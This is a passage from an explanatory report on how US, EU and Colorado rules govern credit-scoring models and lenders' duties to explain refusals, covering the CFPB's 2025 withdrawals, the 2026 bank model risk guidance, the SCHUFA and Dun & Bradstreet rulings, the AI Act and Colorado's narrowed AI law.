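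Banks moved their loans in stages to a new system that based capital requirements on the banks' own estimates of default risk. *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) compares two banks' estimates for the same firm in the same year, when only one bank's estimate affected its capital requirement. The estimates that affected capital requirements were 22% to 29% lower. Yet interest rates on those loans were similar or higher, which suggests that the banks knew how risky the loans were. Using actual default rates instead of the banks' estimates would have raised the capital required for these loans by €34.7 billion, or 76%.

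Banks understated risk more where they had more to gain from it, and the mismatch between capital and losses was worse where the rules gave banks more discretion. The understatement would also have been hard for an inspector to spot. The researchers found no significant change in a borrower's estimated risk when an existing loan moved to the new system. But for loans made after the reform, the estimates fell further short of actual defaults than for loans made just before it. Behn and colleagues infer that the reform made the models less reliable by changing the banks' incentives. In *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, a Cato Institute brief based on the study, they conclude that simpler and more transparent rules would do more for financial stability.

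This is a serious warning about inspection, because supervisors had examined and approved the models. But the simpler alternative in Germany was a capital charge that did not depend on a bank's own risk estimates, not a rule requiring readable models. The study also did not weigh the harm against possible benefits, such as better allocation of credit. Requiring scorecards might have made the low estimates easier to trace, but banks would still have had a reason to choose the scorecards that gave them the lowest capital requirements.

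## Have the US rules survived pressure to loosen them?

The duty to give reasons has survived in the statute, the regulation and the official commentary. But the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) has withdrawn its guidance on how the duty applies to complex models and cut back its enforcement. Bank supervisors have replaced their model risk guidance with a much looser version. Most of this loosening followed from a change of government, and competition between lenders probably played a smaller part.

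| Legal layer | Duty to give reasons | Bank supervision of models |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | Unchanged | General powers against unsafe practices |
| Regulation | Same wording on reasons; no ban on disparate impact since July 2026 | No equivalent for lending models |
| Official commentary | Same wording on reasons | No equivalent |
| Guidance | CFPB withdrew both circulars on complex models in May 2025 | Agencies replaced the 2011 guidance in April 2026 |
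| Enforcement | CFPB is doing less; states, other agencies and applicants can still act | No criticism of a bank just for departing from the guidance |

### Flexibility, then a warning

In September 2017, the CFPB issued its first no-action letter, to the online lender Upstart. In such a letter, an agency's staff say they do not intend to recommend action against a company over a particular practice. Upstart used applicants' education and job history as well as their credit files, which exposed it to claims of discrimination because education can be closely related to race. In return, Upstart agreed to send the CFPB data on its lending. The letter did not bind other agencies or stop applicants from suing.

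Two years later, the CFPB published results that Upstart had supplied. The company's model approved 27% more applicants than a traditional model, and the average interest rate on approved loans was 16% lower. The two models differed in both type and the data they used, so the results do not isolate the effect of either.

The CFPB gave Upstart a second letter in November 2020, meant to last three years. In 2022 Upstart told the bureau it wanted to add many variables to its model, and the bureau asked for time to review them. Upstart then asked the bureau to end the letter, giving up the legal protection it provided so that it could change the model without waiting.

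The bureau had meanwhile tried to reassure other lenders. In a July 2020 blog post, CFPB officials acknowledged that lenders were unsure how to give reasons when they used machine learning. They stressed that Regulation B was already flexible, since it did not require a lender to explain how or why a factor counted against an applicant, or to choose its reasons from a fixed list. They also invited lenders to test new approaches under the bureau's innovation policies, which included no-action letters.

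The CFPB's tone changed in May 2022 with *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions* (2022), known as Circular 2022-03, which addressed lenders whose models were too complex for them to identify the reasons for a refusal. The bureau said that such a lender may not use the model, and that a lender's failure to understand its own methods was "not a cognizable defense". In a note, it added that post hoc explanations only approximate a model, and that lenders must be able to validate those approximations, which might be impossible for less interpretable models.

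The circular was the closest any US agency had come to turning the duty to give notice into a requirement that the model itself be understandable. But it did not contradict the 2020 post, which was about the form of the notice, not its accuracy.

Circular 2023-03, issued in September 2023, dealt with vague reasons. The CFPB had found that some lenders relied too heavily on the checklist of reasons in the bureau's sample notice. According to American Banker's *CFPB issues guidance on credit denials that use artificial intelligence*, the bureau warned that "overly broad" or vague reasons would not comply. For example, if a lender cut someone's credit limit because of the kinds of shop they used, "purchasing history" would probably be too vague. The bureau thought specific reasons mattered most when a model used data that people would not expect to affect their credit.

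### What the 2025 withdrawals removed

The CFPB withdrew both circulars on May 12, 2025, according to *Withdrawn Guidance*, the bureau's official list. They were among 67 documents it withdrew that day, on subjects as varied as overdraft fees, medical debt and car repossession.

The bureau gave three reasons for the withdrawals in the Federal Register (2025). It wanted to keep guidance only where it was necessary and reduced the burden of compliance. It was also reducing enforcement in response to the president's directives, so it had less need for guidance. And it believed nobody was entitled to rely on documents that had never been binding. The bureau added that some of its guidance had gone beyond the law, but neither of its two examples concerned the reasons lenders give for refusing credit. It described the withdrawals as "not necessarily final" and planned to keep reviewing the documents.

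The National Consumer Law Center (2026), an advocacy group for low-income consumers, argues that the mass withdrawal was not a judgment on the circulars' merits. The list of withdrawn documents supports this, because it also includes the bureau's January 2025 policy on no-action letters, the kind of protection Upstart had received. The bureau would have had reason to keep that policy if it had been trying to help lenders adopt complex models.

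A later withdrawal was different. Law360's *CFPB Scraps 'Outdated' Credit Access Program Guidelines* reports that the bureau dropped a 2020 advisory on lending programmes for underserved communities because it had changed the underlying rules. The bureau had not changed the rules on reasons when it withdrew the two circulars. Much of what they contained therefore still follows from the law:

| Point in the circulars | What still supports it |
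|---|---|
| Complexity does not excuse a lender from giving reasons | The statute and regulation, which make no exception for any technology |
| A lender may not tick the nearest reason on a sample form | The official commentary, which requires the factors actually used |
| A lender must validate its post hoc explanations | Only the general requirement that reasons be accurate |
| Unexpected data call for more detailed reasons | Only the general requirement that reasons be specific |

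Lenders gained some freedom on the last two points. A lender that writes "purchasing history" can now argue that it has named the factor and need not explain further. Validating explanations still has some legal value, because Regulation B excuses certain inadvertent errors in notices if the lender had procedures reasonably designed to avoid them. A lender that had never tested its explanations would struggle to use that defence, but there is now no federal consumer guidance directing lenders to test them.

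### The 2026 changes to Regulation B

The CFPB's changes to Regulation B, which took effect in July 2026, went further than the withdrawals because they altered a binding rule. Rouzer (2026), in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, lists three:

- The bureau removed liability for unjustified disparate impact.
- It narrowed the ban on discouraging people from applying. That ban had, for example, stopped lenders from avoiding Black neighbourhoods when they placed branches or advertised.
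- It prohibited certain special purpose credit programmes, which lend to groups that have faced documented disadvantages.

The duty to give reasons is not on the list, and the commentary on reasons kept its wording.

The first change still affects how well lenders need to understand their models. Suppose a card lender using boosted trees approves 70% of white applicants and 58% of Black applicants. Under the old test, the lender might have had to justify whatever caused the gap and answer a complainant who proposed a less harmful model. To prepare, it needed to know which inputs produced the gap, whether they predicted default, and whether another version of the model would narrow the gap. The lender doesn't need to know any of this to write a refusal notice, which concerns a single applicant.

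Disparate-impact liability therefore gave lenders a reason to study their models as a whole, which the notice duty did not. Mortgage lenders still have that reason, because the Fair Housing Act covers mortgages and the Supreme Court recognised disparate-impact claims under it in 2015. States also have their own laws. For cards and personal loans, though, the regulation no longer contains the main federal source of this pressure.

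It could return through the courts. On October 29, 2026, the National Urban League and an association of community development groups in Massachusetts sued the CFPB to stop all three changes. Their lawyers are from the Legal Defense Fund, a civil rights organisation, and the National Consumer Law Center, where Rouzer works. The case will not settle how accurate a lender's reasons must be, because it doesn't concern that part of the regulation.

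### What happens to a lender that gives wrong reasons?

A duty can keep its wording and still lose much of its force if nobody enforces it. In the May 2025 Federal Register notice, the CFPB said it was reducing its enforcement to areas where a statute required it to act. It pointed out that state attorneys general, bank supervisors, the Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department had overlapping powers. The bureau also committed to giving low priority to cases against companies that had not followed the withdrawn guidance.

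Before the change of government, the bureau had started to examine the reasons produced by complex models. In a January 2025 supervisory report, it said it had told lenders to test their methods for selecting reasons. This work happens inside examinations, so the public rarely learns which lender was involved or what the examiners found. It is also easy to stop without changing the law.

States can take over some of the enforcement. In July 2025, the Massachusetts attorney general announced a $2.5 million settlement with the student lender Earnest over its use of AI in underwriting. The allegations mainly concerned discrimination but also covered inaccurate reasons in refusal notices. A settlement does not produce a court ruling, so it doesn't show other lenders how a judge would identify the principal reasons for a complex model's decision.

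Refused applicants can also sue under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. An individual can recover actual losses and up to $10,000 in punitive damages. In a class action, total punitive damages cannot exceed $500,000 or 1% of the lender's net worth, whichever is less. These limits are low for a large lender. The hypothetical lender with 100,000 applications a year, whose more flexible model saved it $1.68 million a year, would refuse 30,000 people. If all of them received inaccurate reasons and joined one class action, they would get less than $17 each in punitive damages, and about four months of the lender's savings would cover the full $500,000.

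The lender would also have to pay the applicants' legal fees and any losses they could prove, and an agency could add civil penalties. But an applicant given the wrong reason would first have to discover that it was wrong, and would then find it hard to prove a loss. Someone who reads "card utilisation" on a notice cannot tell that the model gave them a low score mainly because of a thin file. Detecting the mistake usually requires access to the model, which examiners have and applicants do not. The cut in federal enforcement therefore matters more for complex models than it would have for scorecards, whose reasons are easier to check.

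### The new guidance for banks

The largest loosening came on April 17, 2026, when the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced the 2011 model risk guidance. The table draws on the OCC's bulletin to banks, *Model Risk Management* (2026), and on a comparison by the law firm Orrick, *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026).

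| Subject | 2011 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as a model | Any quantitative method that uses statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theories to produce estimates | Only complex methods that use statistical, economic or financial theories; simple arithmetic and fixed rules do not count |
| Most relevant to | Banks with at least $1 billion in assets | Banks with over $30 billion in assets |
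| Effective challenge | Incentives, competence and influence | Expertise, sufficient independence, and standing in the bank |
| Who validates | Detailed expectations about reporting lines, pay and authority | Quality of the review matters more than organisational structure |
| How to validate | Conceptual soundness, monitoring and outcomes analysis, with detailed advice | The same three elements, described briefly |
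| Generative and agentic AI | No exclusion | Outside the guidance |
| If a bank does not follow it | Banks in practice expected criticism | No supervisory criticism for that reason alone |

The promise not to criticise banks, which looks like the most drastic change, partly restated rules the agencies had adopted in 2021, under which examiners would not criticise a bank merely for departing from guidance. The agencies also kept the power to act against violations of law and against unsafe practices that result from poor model risk management. An examiner can still object if a bank is losing money on an untested model. But examiners no longer have a detailed text to point to before the losses appear, and a bank that disagrees with them can now quote the guidance in its own defence.

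A bank could argue that a scorecard with 12 characteristics is not complex enough to meet the new definition because, although it comes from a statistical method, using it requires only addition. If supervisors accepted that argument, the definition would favour legible models, since a bank that kept its scorecard would have less to validate than one that switched to a boosted-tree model, which is plainly complex. The advantage would be small because the penalty for not validating the complex model has also shrunk.

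The new guidance also lets banks adjust their effort to how much a model matters. A bank weighs a model's inherent risk, which includes its complexity and the quality of its data, against its materiality. Materiality depends on how much business relies on the model and what the model is for. Orrick suggests that a bank could list and monitor a low-risk, immaterial model and keep its more rigorous checks for others. This is sensible for a model that predicts how many staff a branch needs, and it should change little for a large bank's main credit card model, which would clearly be material.

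The $30 billion threshold has a wider effect because it excludes the great majority of US banks, although the banks above it hold most of the industry's assets. Suppose the bank that wanted to replace its scorecard with boosted trees in 2015 had $20 billion in assets and tried again in May 2026. In 2015, it had to plan for an examiner who might dispute its evidence of conceptual soundness, its sensitivity tests and the independence of its validators. In 2026, the guidance is less relevant to a bank of its size unless its models are unusually numerous or complex. The developers' colleagues could review the model if they did so rigorously, and the bank's most definite remaining obligation would be the notice duty.

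The looser treatment of validators carries a risk, because Behn and colleagues found evidence that German banks understated risk most where they had the most to gain. The 2026 guidance still calls for validators to be independent enough to be objective, but according to Orrick's comparison, it gives much less detail on how to secure that independence. If a bank's validators report to the head of lending, their review may well look rigorous but miss the problem that would have cost the most to fix.

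### What the guidance leaves out

The agencies excluded generative AI, which produces text or other content, and agentic AI, which can take actions on its own. They called both "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance still covers boosted trees and ordinary neural networks. It probably also covers tabular foundation models, since they predict outcomes instead of writing text, but the OCC bulletin does not define generative AI.

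The guidance would therefore not cover a bank's use of a language model to read applicants' bank statements and recommend decisions, although such a model is harder to understand than anything the guidance does cover. Orrick advises banks to manage these systems under their broader risk policies. The notice duty would still apply in full, so if the model's recommendation led to a refusal, the bank would have to identify the factors behind the refusal. An explanation written by the same model might not be accurate, even if it were fluent.

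The agencies have a reasonable argument for leaving these systems out, since detailed rules for a technology that changes every few months could soon be useless. They planned to issue a request for information on banks' use of AI "in the near future", which could lead to something better suited to the technology. But excluding these systems without an alternative leaves banks with no standard to meet for them, and some banks will prefer that to an unsuitable standard.

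The agencies also rescinded the 1997 bulletin, which called for managers to understand their credit scoring models thoroughly, and a 2021 handbook, which called for OCC examiners to consider how well a bank's staff could explain its AI models. The new guidance keeps conceptual soundness as a part of validation, so a bank should still be able to defend its model's design, but that is a weaker expectation than thorough understanding.

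### The arguments for looser rules

Banks complained more about paperwork than about having to understand their models. According to Orrick, they had spent heavily on regular validation, documentation and separate teams for model risk, and examiners were applying the 2011 guidance more rigidly than intended. Community banks had the strongest case. In 2025 the OCC had to clarify that its guidance did not require them to validate every model once a year. Before then, a small bank with two modellers could easily have spent much of their time on these annual validations.

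The Federal Reserve gave similar reasons for the change in its letter to examiners, citing fifteen years of supervisory experience, comments from the industry and advances in modelling. Those advances make detailed advice from 2011 less useful, but they could also be a reason against the change, because banks now use models that are harder to check.

Objections to the CFPB's guidance were mostly about procedure. In *CFPB withdraws interpretive rules, advisory opinions, policy statements, more*, America's Credit Unions, a trade group for member-owned lenders, says it wanted the bureau to regulate through formal rules, which are open to public comment, instead of through guidance. This is a fair criticism of Circular 2022-03, whose note on validating explanations introduced an expensive expectation without a public debate about how lenders could meet it. The criticism does not apply to the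 expectation itself, which the bureau could have proposed as a rule.

The argument for lighter notices is that they would give more people access to credit. If a lender avoids a more accurate model because it cannot be sure of the reasons for the model's refusals, the older model will turn down some people who would have repaid. They lose a loan so that other applicants can receive a more reliable list of four factors, which many of them may never use. In Zhao and Cochran's simulations, people with damaged credit records had the most to gain when a cautious lender switched to boosted trees.

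The notice duty no longer stops lenders from using such models, which weakens that argument. Nonbank lenders have used them for years under the same duty, and the best explanation methods are good enough for many notices. A regulator could help more by specifying which methods are acceptable than by accepting less accurate reasons. Lenders would then know in advance what to do, and applicants could still rely on their notices.

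### The advocates' replies

The National Consumer Law Center made the opposing case in August 2026, in reply to questions from Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee. It argued that the law already sets a clear standard for explaining refusals and Congress should be wary of weakening it. It asked the committee to reject regulatory sandboxes, which let companies test products under relaxed rules, as well as safe harbours and any attempt to override state consumer law. In its view, these would shift the cost of misconduct from companies to the people they harm.

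The centre also wanted Congress to extend the duty. Landlords and banks that turn people away because of a consumer report have to say where the report came from, but unlike lenders, they do not have to give reasons. A bank can also freeze or close an account because a fraud model has flagged it, often without explaining why. In 2022 the CFPB ordered Wells Fargo to pay $160 million to more than a million people whose accounts it had wrongly frozen or closed, largely because of an automated fraud system. The lack of a notice duty may have helped banks adopt neural networks for fraud detection, but the Wells Fargo case shows that customers can be harmed when an automated system makes mistakes.

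A bill in Congress could affect the notice duty more directly than anything the agencies have done. Section 10509 of the Digital Asset Market Clarity Act, as drafted in September 2026, would let financial firms seek exemptions from the laws that govern their services while they test AI. Nine civil rights, housing and consumer groups warned Senate leaders in a letter that the exemptions would be sweeping and the safeguards inadequate (Common Cause et al., 2026). They named the Equal Credit Opportunity Act among the laws whose protections could erode. If an exemption covered that act's duty to give reasons, a lender could test an opaque model on real applicants without having to explain why it refused them.

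The groups have good reason to worry about a test without enforcement, but in their letter they focus on discrimination and say little about what regulators might learn. A limited test could be useful if the lender had to record its reasons and let an independent team check them against the model. Upstart at least gave the CFPB data in return for its first no-action letter. An exemption that required no data would add risk with very little benefit to the public.

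### A disagreement inside the Federal Reserve

In July 2026 Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, called for lighter regulation of low-risk uses of AI and described working with foreign regulators to promote innovation in banking, as Campbell (2026), in *Bowman*, reported for American Banker. A week later she said that AI could expand access to credit and that banks should decide for themselves how best to use it, according to Campbell (2026), in *Fed's Bowman*.

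Michael Barr, who held the same post until February 2025 and is still a governor, has been more worried. In his last weeks in the post, he also wanted to revise the rules on model risk, but for a different reason. Banking Dive quoted him as saying that they might need updating because AI methods are complex and hard to explain. Fourteen months later, the agencies revised the guidance but excluded the least explainable systems from it.

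Barr returned to the subject in Milan on November 16, 2026, in *Some potential financial stability implications of artificial intelligence* (Barr, 2026), his fourth speech in a year devoted entirely to AI. He warned that developers struggle to make their models "well controlled, numerically and legally precise, explainable, and replicable" (Reuters, *Fed’s Barr warns on AI risks to financial system*, 2026). He also wanted to reduce the risk that AI would reinforce biases in consumer lending. Most of his other concerns were about markets and security, such as trading programs that behave alike, cyberattacks, and software agents that could speed up a bank run.

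Of the people the Federal Reserve surveyed for its latest report on financial stability, 87% named AI as a salient risk. Their main worries were cyberattacks, complicated financing of AI companies and a fall in share prices, which suggests that they share Barr's concern about AI but not necessarily about explanations. Barr's warning matters because he is an experienced supervisor, but he no longer directs supervision, and his warning did not change any rule.

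Supervisors still give the subject some attention. PYMNTS's *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) reports that the OCC is giving its examiners a framework for reviewing AI. How much oversight this restores will depend on whether examiners may object to a well-performing model that nobody at the bank can explain.

### Competition or a change of government?

Competition gives banks a motive to seek looser rules, since nonbank lenders do not have to justify their models to examiners. Barr warned in February 2025 that nonbanks might be "more nimble and risk-forward" with AI and could draw financial activity into less transparent parts of the system (Treasury & Risk, *AI's Speed Presents Risks to Financial Markets*, 2025). Regulators could remove the imbalance by supervising nonbanks more closely or banks less. In April 2026 the agencies relaxed the rules for banks.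 Barr prefers to treat similar risks alike, and told a 2026 conference that fair lending law should apply equally to "a Fintech or a bank" (transcript in NCRC, *Michael Barr*, 2026).

Competition was probably not the main cause of the loosening, which did not follow the growth of nonbank lending. Online lenders doubled their share of personal loans between 2015 and 2019, but the agencies kept the 2011 guidance throughout. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation adopted it in 2017, and the OCC published its handbook on explaining AI models in 2021. The size threshold doesn't fit well with competition as the main cause either. Large banks compete most directly with online lenders over complex models, but the new guidance gives the most relief to banks below $30 billion, many of which have no such models.

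The changes to consumer rules fit a political explanation much better. The CFPB withdrew 67 documents on one day, citing the president's directives, and most of them had nothing to do with AI. It removed disparate-impact liability after the president ordered agencies, in an April 2025 executive order, to eliminate it wherever possible. It also rescinded two older bulletins under the same order, according to its list of withdrawn guidance. Disparate-impact liability covered both banks and nonbanks, so removing it did not narrow the gap between them.

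Politics is only part of the explanation. The director who approved Upstart's first letter was a Democratic appointee, and President Trump's first administration left the 2011 guidance on models in place for four years. By 2026, banks had more complaints and were using more machine learning, which gave a government that favoured deregulation a more obvious target. Competition probably helped create the demand for looser rules, while the change of government determined when the agencies acted on it and how far they went.

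In American Banker's *Fed's Barr*, Barr warns of a "race to the bottom" and says that regulation tends to weaken when people grow complacent or the political mood in Washington changes. Lenders benefit briefly, and the losses come later. If he is right, a rule is most vulnerable after a long period without a crisis, whether or not competitors are gaining ground. The 2011 guidance fits this pattern because it followed a financial crisis and lasted fifteen years, but one example cannot establish the pattern.

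The notice duty may have been safer because banks and nonbanks both bear its costs, so neither group can blame it for losing business to the other. It also costs little, and only Congress can repeal it. The next change of government will better show how much competition matters. A new administration could reissue both circulars within weeks. If it did but left the bank guidance unchanged for fear of driving more lending to nonbanks, competition would look much more important than it does now.

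## What do newer laws in Europe and Colorado demand?

Newer laws in Europe and Colorado give refused applicants various rights to an explanation, to their data and to human review, but none requires lenders to use a model that people can understand. The European Union's AI Act comes closest. Its rules for credit models, which apply from December 2027, require that a lender's staff be able to interpret a model's output. Colorado passed a similar law in 2024 but replaced it with a narrower one before the original took effect.

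### When a score counts as a decision

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions that a machine makes alone and that significantly affect someone. A company may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with that person, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. The person can also ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved".

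It was unclear whether these rules covered credit bureaus, which calculate scores but leave the lending decision to banks. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), better known as the SCHUFA ruling after the German credit bureau involved, settled much of this. A lender had turned down a woman, identified only as OQ, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked the bureau to send her its data on her and to erase some entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its methods, but refused to reveal which factors it had used or how it had weighted them, because it considered these trade secrets. It added that its clients made the actual decisions.

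The German court hearing the case saw a gap in the law. The bureau would not have to explain the score because it had not made the decision, and the bank could not explain the score because it did not know how the bureau had calculated it. The European judges closed the gap by treating the score itself as an automated decision when it plays "a determining role" in whether someone gets credit. According to the German court, a low score almost always led banks to refuse a loan. US law deals with the same problem by letting lenders pass on the bureau's list of key factors.

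The ruling affects how banks use scores more than how bureaus build them. Suppose one bank refuses everyone with a score below 500, while another has loan officers look at each low scorer's income and approve a third of them. The same bureau's score would count as an automated decision at the first bank but probably not at the second. A bank that wanted to avoid the restriction could give its loan officers more say without changing the model. Switching to a simpler model would not help, because a scorecard can determine the outcome just as fully as boosted trees.

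The German court still had to decide whether an exception allowed SCHUFA's scoring, as MediaLaws' *The Schufa ruling* explains. One possible exception was a German law that permits the use of scores only if the data are demonstrably relevant under a "scientifically recognised mathematical statistical method". The court doubted that this law was enough, because it regulated the use of scores and not their creation. Even if the law were enough, its wording would hardly limit the choice of model, because it fits logistic regression and boosted trees equally well, as does "accepted statistical principles" in Regulation B.

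### What a bureau must explain

The SCHUFA ruling established when people have a right to an explanation, but left open what the explanation had to contain. The Court of Justice of the European Union took up that question in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile operator had refused a woman identified as CK a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit bureau Dun & Bradstreet had found her credit standing too low. The bureau resisted giving her more information, citing trade secrecy. The information it had already given her suggested that her credit was very good, and that the bureau had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting".

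An expert appointed by a Vienna court thought CK should receive the data used, the mathematical formula, the value she got for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. For a scorecard, that would be the whole points table. The expert also wanted the bureau to supply a list of scores it had calculated by the same rule over the surrounding year, so that CK could check hers.

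The European judges instead held that CK had a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, in a concise and intelligible form. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would meet that standard. The complexity of a model does not excuse a company from explaining it. The judges suggested that it could be enough to tell people how far different data would have changed the result.

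This last suggestion could produce a much more useful explanation than a US refusal notice. The hypothetical scorecard applicant scored 85 points and needed 145 to pass. A lender could tell them that a perfect payment record would have left them 5 points short, and the best possible card utilisation 15 points short. Only a much older first account would have been enough by itself.

A lender can produce the same kind of explanation for a complex model by changing the applicant's record and running the model again. For the earlier applicant with a thin file and high card utilisation, this would show that paying down the card would have led to approval. A notice based on Shapley values could leave that out.

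The lender would still have to choose which changes to report. It could pick a change that sounds reasonable but that the applicant cannot make, or one that draws attention away from an embarrassing input. The ruling does not specify how to choose, which leaves a problem similar to choosing a benchmark for a scorecard.

### When the formula is a trade secret

A bureau cannot refuse an explanation just by calling its formula a trade secret. If it believes the required information includes a trade secret, it must give that information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the applicant may see. The judges also ruled out an Austrian provision that generally denied people access to their data when disclosure would compromise a business secret.

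An applicant may therefore learn which data counted and what would have changed the result without seeing the weights. The authority can compare the explanation with the actual calculation, but the applicant cannot. CK had reason to be suspicious because the bureau's account of her credit plainly contradicted the refusal. A plausible but wrong explanation would have been much harder for her to spot.

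The main weakness of this right is how long it can take to enforce. An Austrian court ruled in CK's favour in October 2019, and she was still trying to enforce the ruling when the European judgment came in February 2025. Few people would pursue a €10 phone contract for that long, so the right will probably matter most where authorities act on their own initiative or bureaus change their standard explanations.

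### The AI Act's duties for credit models

The GDPR mostly helps people after a decision, while the AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, also regulates how companies build and run a model. It classes AI systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness or set their credit scores as high-risk, except those used to detect financial fraud. The company that develops such a system must manage its risks, check the quality of its data, document it and test its accuracy. Three further duties concern understanding:

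- **Transparency.** The developer must make the system transparent enough for the lender to interpret its output and use it properly.
- **Human oversight.** The lender must assign trained people to oversee the system. They need to understand its capabilities and limits, interpret its output correctly and be able to override it.
- **Explanation.** A person significantly harmed by a decision can ask the lender for a clear account of the system's role and the main elements of the decision, unless other EU law already gives them this right.

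The first two duties are closer to the US model risk guidance than to the notice duty, because they concern what the lender's own staff understand. Neither requires a readable model. The oversight provision refers to the interpretation tools available, which suggests that a lender could use boosted trees with a post hoc explanation. The act sets no numerical standard for the explanation's accuracy, so a lender using a poor tool might believe it had complied while its staff misread the model.

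These rules were due to apply from August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, partly because the technical standards for companies were not ready. Amendments in 2026 moved the date for credit models to December 2, 2027. The transparency and oversight requirements did not change in substance, so the EU retreated much less than Colorado did.

The delay also gives lenders more time to start using complex models before the rules take effect. The act generally covers a high-risk system already in service only if its design changes significantly after the start date. A bank that introduced boosted trees in 2027 and then left the design alone might avoid most of the duties for years. It would have to weigh that against the drawbacks of keeping an ageing model as borrowers' behaviour changed.

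### How Colorado narrowed its law

Colorado's 2024 law closely matched the EU's AI Act in approach and scope, according to the CHRO Association, a group for human resources executives. It required companies to use reasonable care to prevent discrimination by high-risk AI systems, including those used in lending. A company that took certain steps, such as assessing each system's impact, would be legally presumed to have used reasonable care, according to the official summary of the Colorado General Assembly's *SB205* (2024).

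| Duty | 2024 law | Law from January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination | Yes | No, but other discrimination law still applies |
| Risk management programme | Yes | No |
| Impact assessment | Yes | No |
| Report discovered discrimination to the attorney general | Within 90 days | No |
| Tell a refused person the principal reasons | Yes | No, only the system's role in the decision |
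| Let people correct wrong data | Yes | Yes |
| Human review | If technically feasible | If commercially reasonable |

Colorado's 2024 law never took effect. Legislators moved its start date from February to June 30, 2026, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler. *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) reports that a federal court temporarily blocked its enforcement on April 27, 2026. Governor Jared Polis signed its replacement on May 14.

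Businesses had pushed for the change. The law firm Lathrop GPM reports that they criticised the broad risk management duties and the impact assessments, both of which the legislature dropped. Elon Musk's company xAI was also challenging the law in court, and the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) warned that the case could delay the replacement too. These objections were mainly about cost and scope. Nobody needed to argue that the law would make predictions less accurate, because it had never required simple models.

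The legislature removed the duties that would have made a company study a system as a whole and kept more of the duties owed to individuals, as the loosening of federal rules did. But it also removed the requirement to state the principal reasons for a decision. This matters less in lending than in housing or employment, because federal law still requires lenders to give reasons.

### What a refused borrower in Colorado will get

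Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, a lender must tell people before it uses automated technology in its decisions. A prominent public notice is enough. If the technology materially influences a refusal, the lender must describe the decision and the technology's role in plain language within 30 days. It must also explain how the person can find out the system's name, its developer, and the types and sources of personal data it used.

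The person can then ask for instructions on how to obtain and correct their data. *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026), in American Banker, summarises this as a duty to show customers all the data that AI used to turn them down. But the act requires applicants to take several steps to get that data, and a lender can withhold trade secrets if it tells the applicant that it has done so.

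A refusal notice may leave out the factor that contains a mistake, such as a wrong card balance. Under the Colorado law, the applicant could still obtain the data and find the mistake, whatever method the lender used to rank its reasons. But an applicant faced with 150 data points may not know which ones matter.

Correcting the balance does not guarantee a new decision. The Colorado act does not require lenders to correct scores or predictions, and they must offer human review only where it is commercially reasonable. The reviewer must have the authority to overturn the decision and may not simply defer to the system. The lender must also give the reviewer enough information to understand the principal factors behind the system's output, but the act does not require it to give those factors to the applicant.

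Only the attorney general can enforce these duties, and companies will usually have 60 days to fix a violation before he acts. The legislature gave his department $46,190 for the first year, assuming it would need 0.4 of an extra full-time employee. That is very little for a law that covers lending, insurance, housing, jobs, education, health care and public services. A lender that carelessly describes its model's role will probably not face enforcement unless many people complain.

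### Pressure over the rules

Colorado's legislature left many details to the attorney general, whose department published draft rules in August 2026. Under the draft, people who are refused would also learn why the company used the technology and what part any human reviewers played, according to the legal blog Byte Back (2026).

Much of the lobbying concerned which decisions the law would cover. The law applies when a system's output is more than a trivial factor in a decision and affects the outcome. The technology trade group CCIA (2026) called this a much lower threshold than California's, which covers only technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. A narrower test would let more lenders avoid the law by keeping a loan officer involved. Consumer groups, including the privacy organisation EPIC, pressed for stronger rules instead.

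Businesses also wanted more time. In October, the US Chamber of Commerce asked for at least twelve months between the final rules and the first obligations (Crenshaw, 2026, *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*). Banking groups also called for changes, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*. The department kept January 1, 2027 as the start date in its October draft, but promised to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations". The Chamber objected that the promise would not bind the department later.

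The department had adopted the final rules by December 2. They expressly cover loan servicing and debt collection as well as lending, and specify when a company may decline a request for human review, according to PYMNTS's *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026). A borrower could therefore have rights under the law when an automated system makes a decision about an existing loan.

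### Which laws affect the choice of model?

| Law | Understandable model | Explanation of one decision | Access to data | Human review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US notice duty | No | Principal reasons | No, though a separate law covers credit reports | No |
| GDPR | No | How the company used the person's data to reach the result | Yes | Yes, for fully automated decisions |
| AI Act | Partly: staff must be able to interpret the output | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | No new right | Staff oversee the system, but applicants get no new right of appeal |
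| Colorado, from 2027 | No | The system's role | Yes | If commercially reasonable |

The rights to see one's data and to have a human review a decision give lenders almost no reason to choose a simpler model. A lender can show applicants their data however its model uses that data, and a reviewer can reconsider an application without knowing how the model scored it. The GDPR's right to an explanation could rule out a model that nobody can explain, but a lender that can rerun its model on altered records should usually be able to comply.

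Colorado's law barely distinguishes between scorecards and complex models. It covers any technology that uses personal data to compute a score for a decision about someone, so replacing boosted trees with an ordinary automated scorecard would not exempt a lender. A very small lender might benefit from an exemption for spreadsheets that require human analysis and do not use machine learning.

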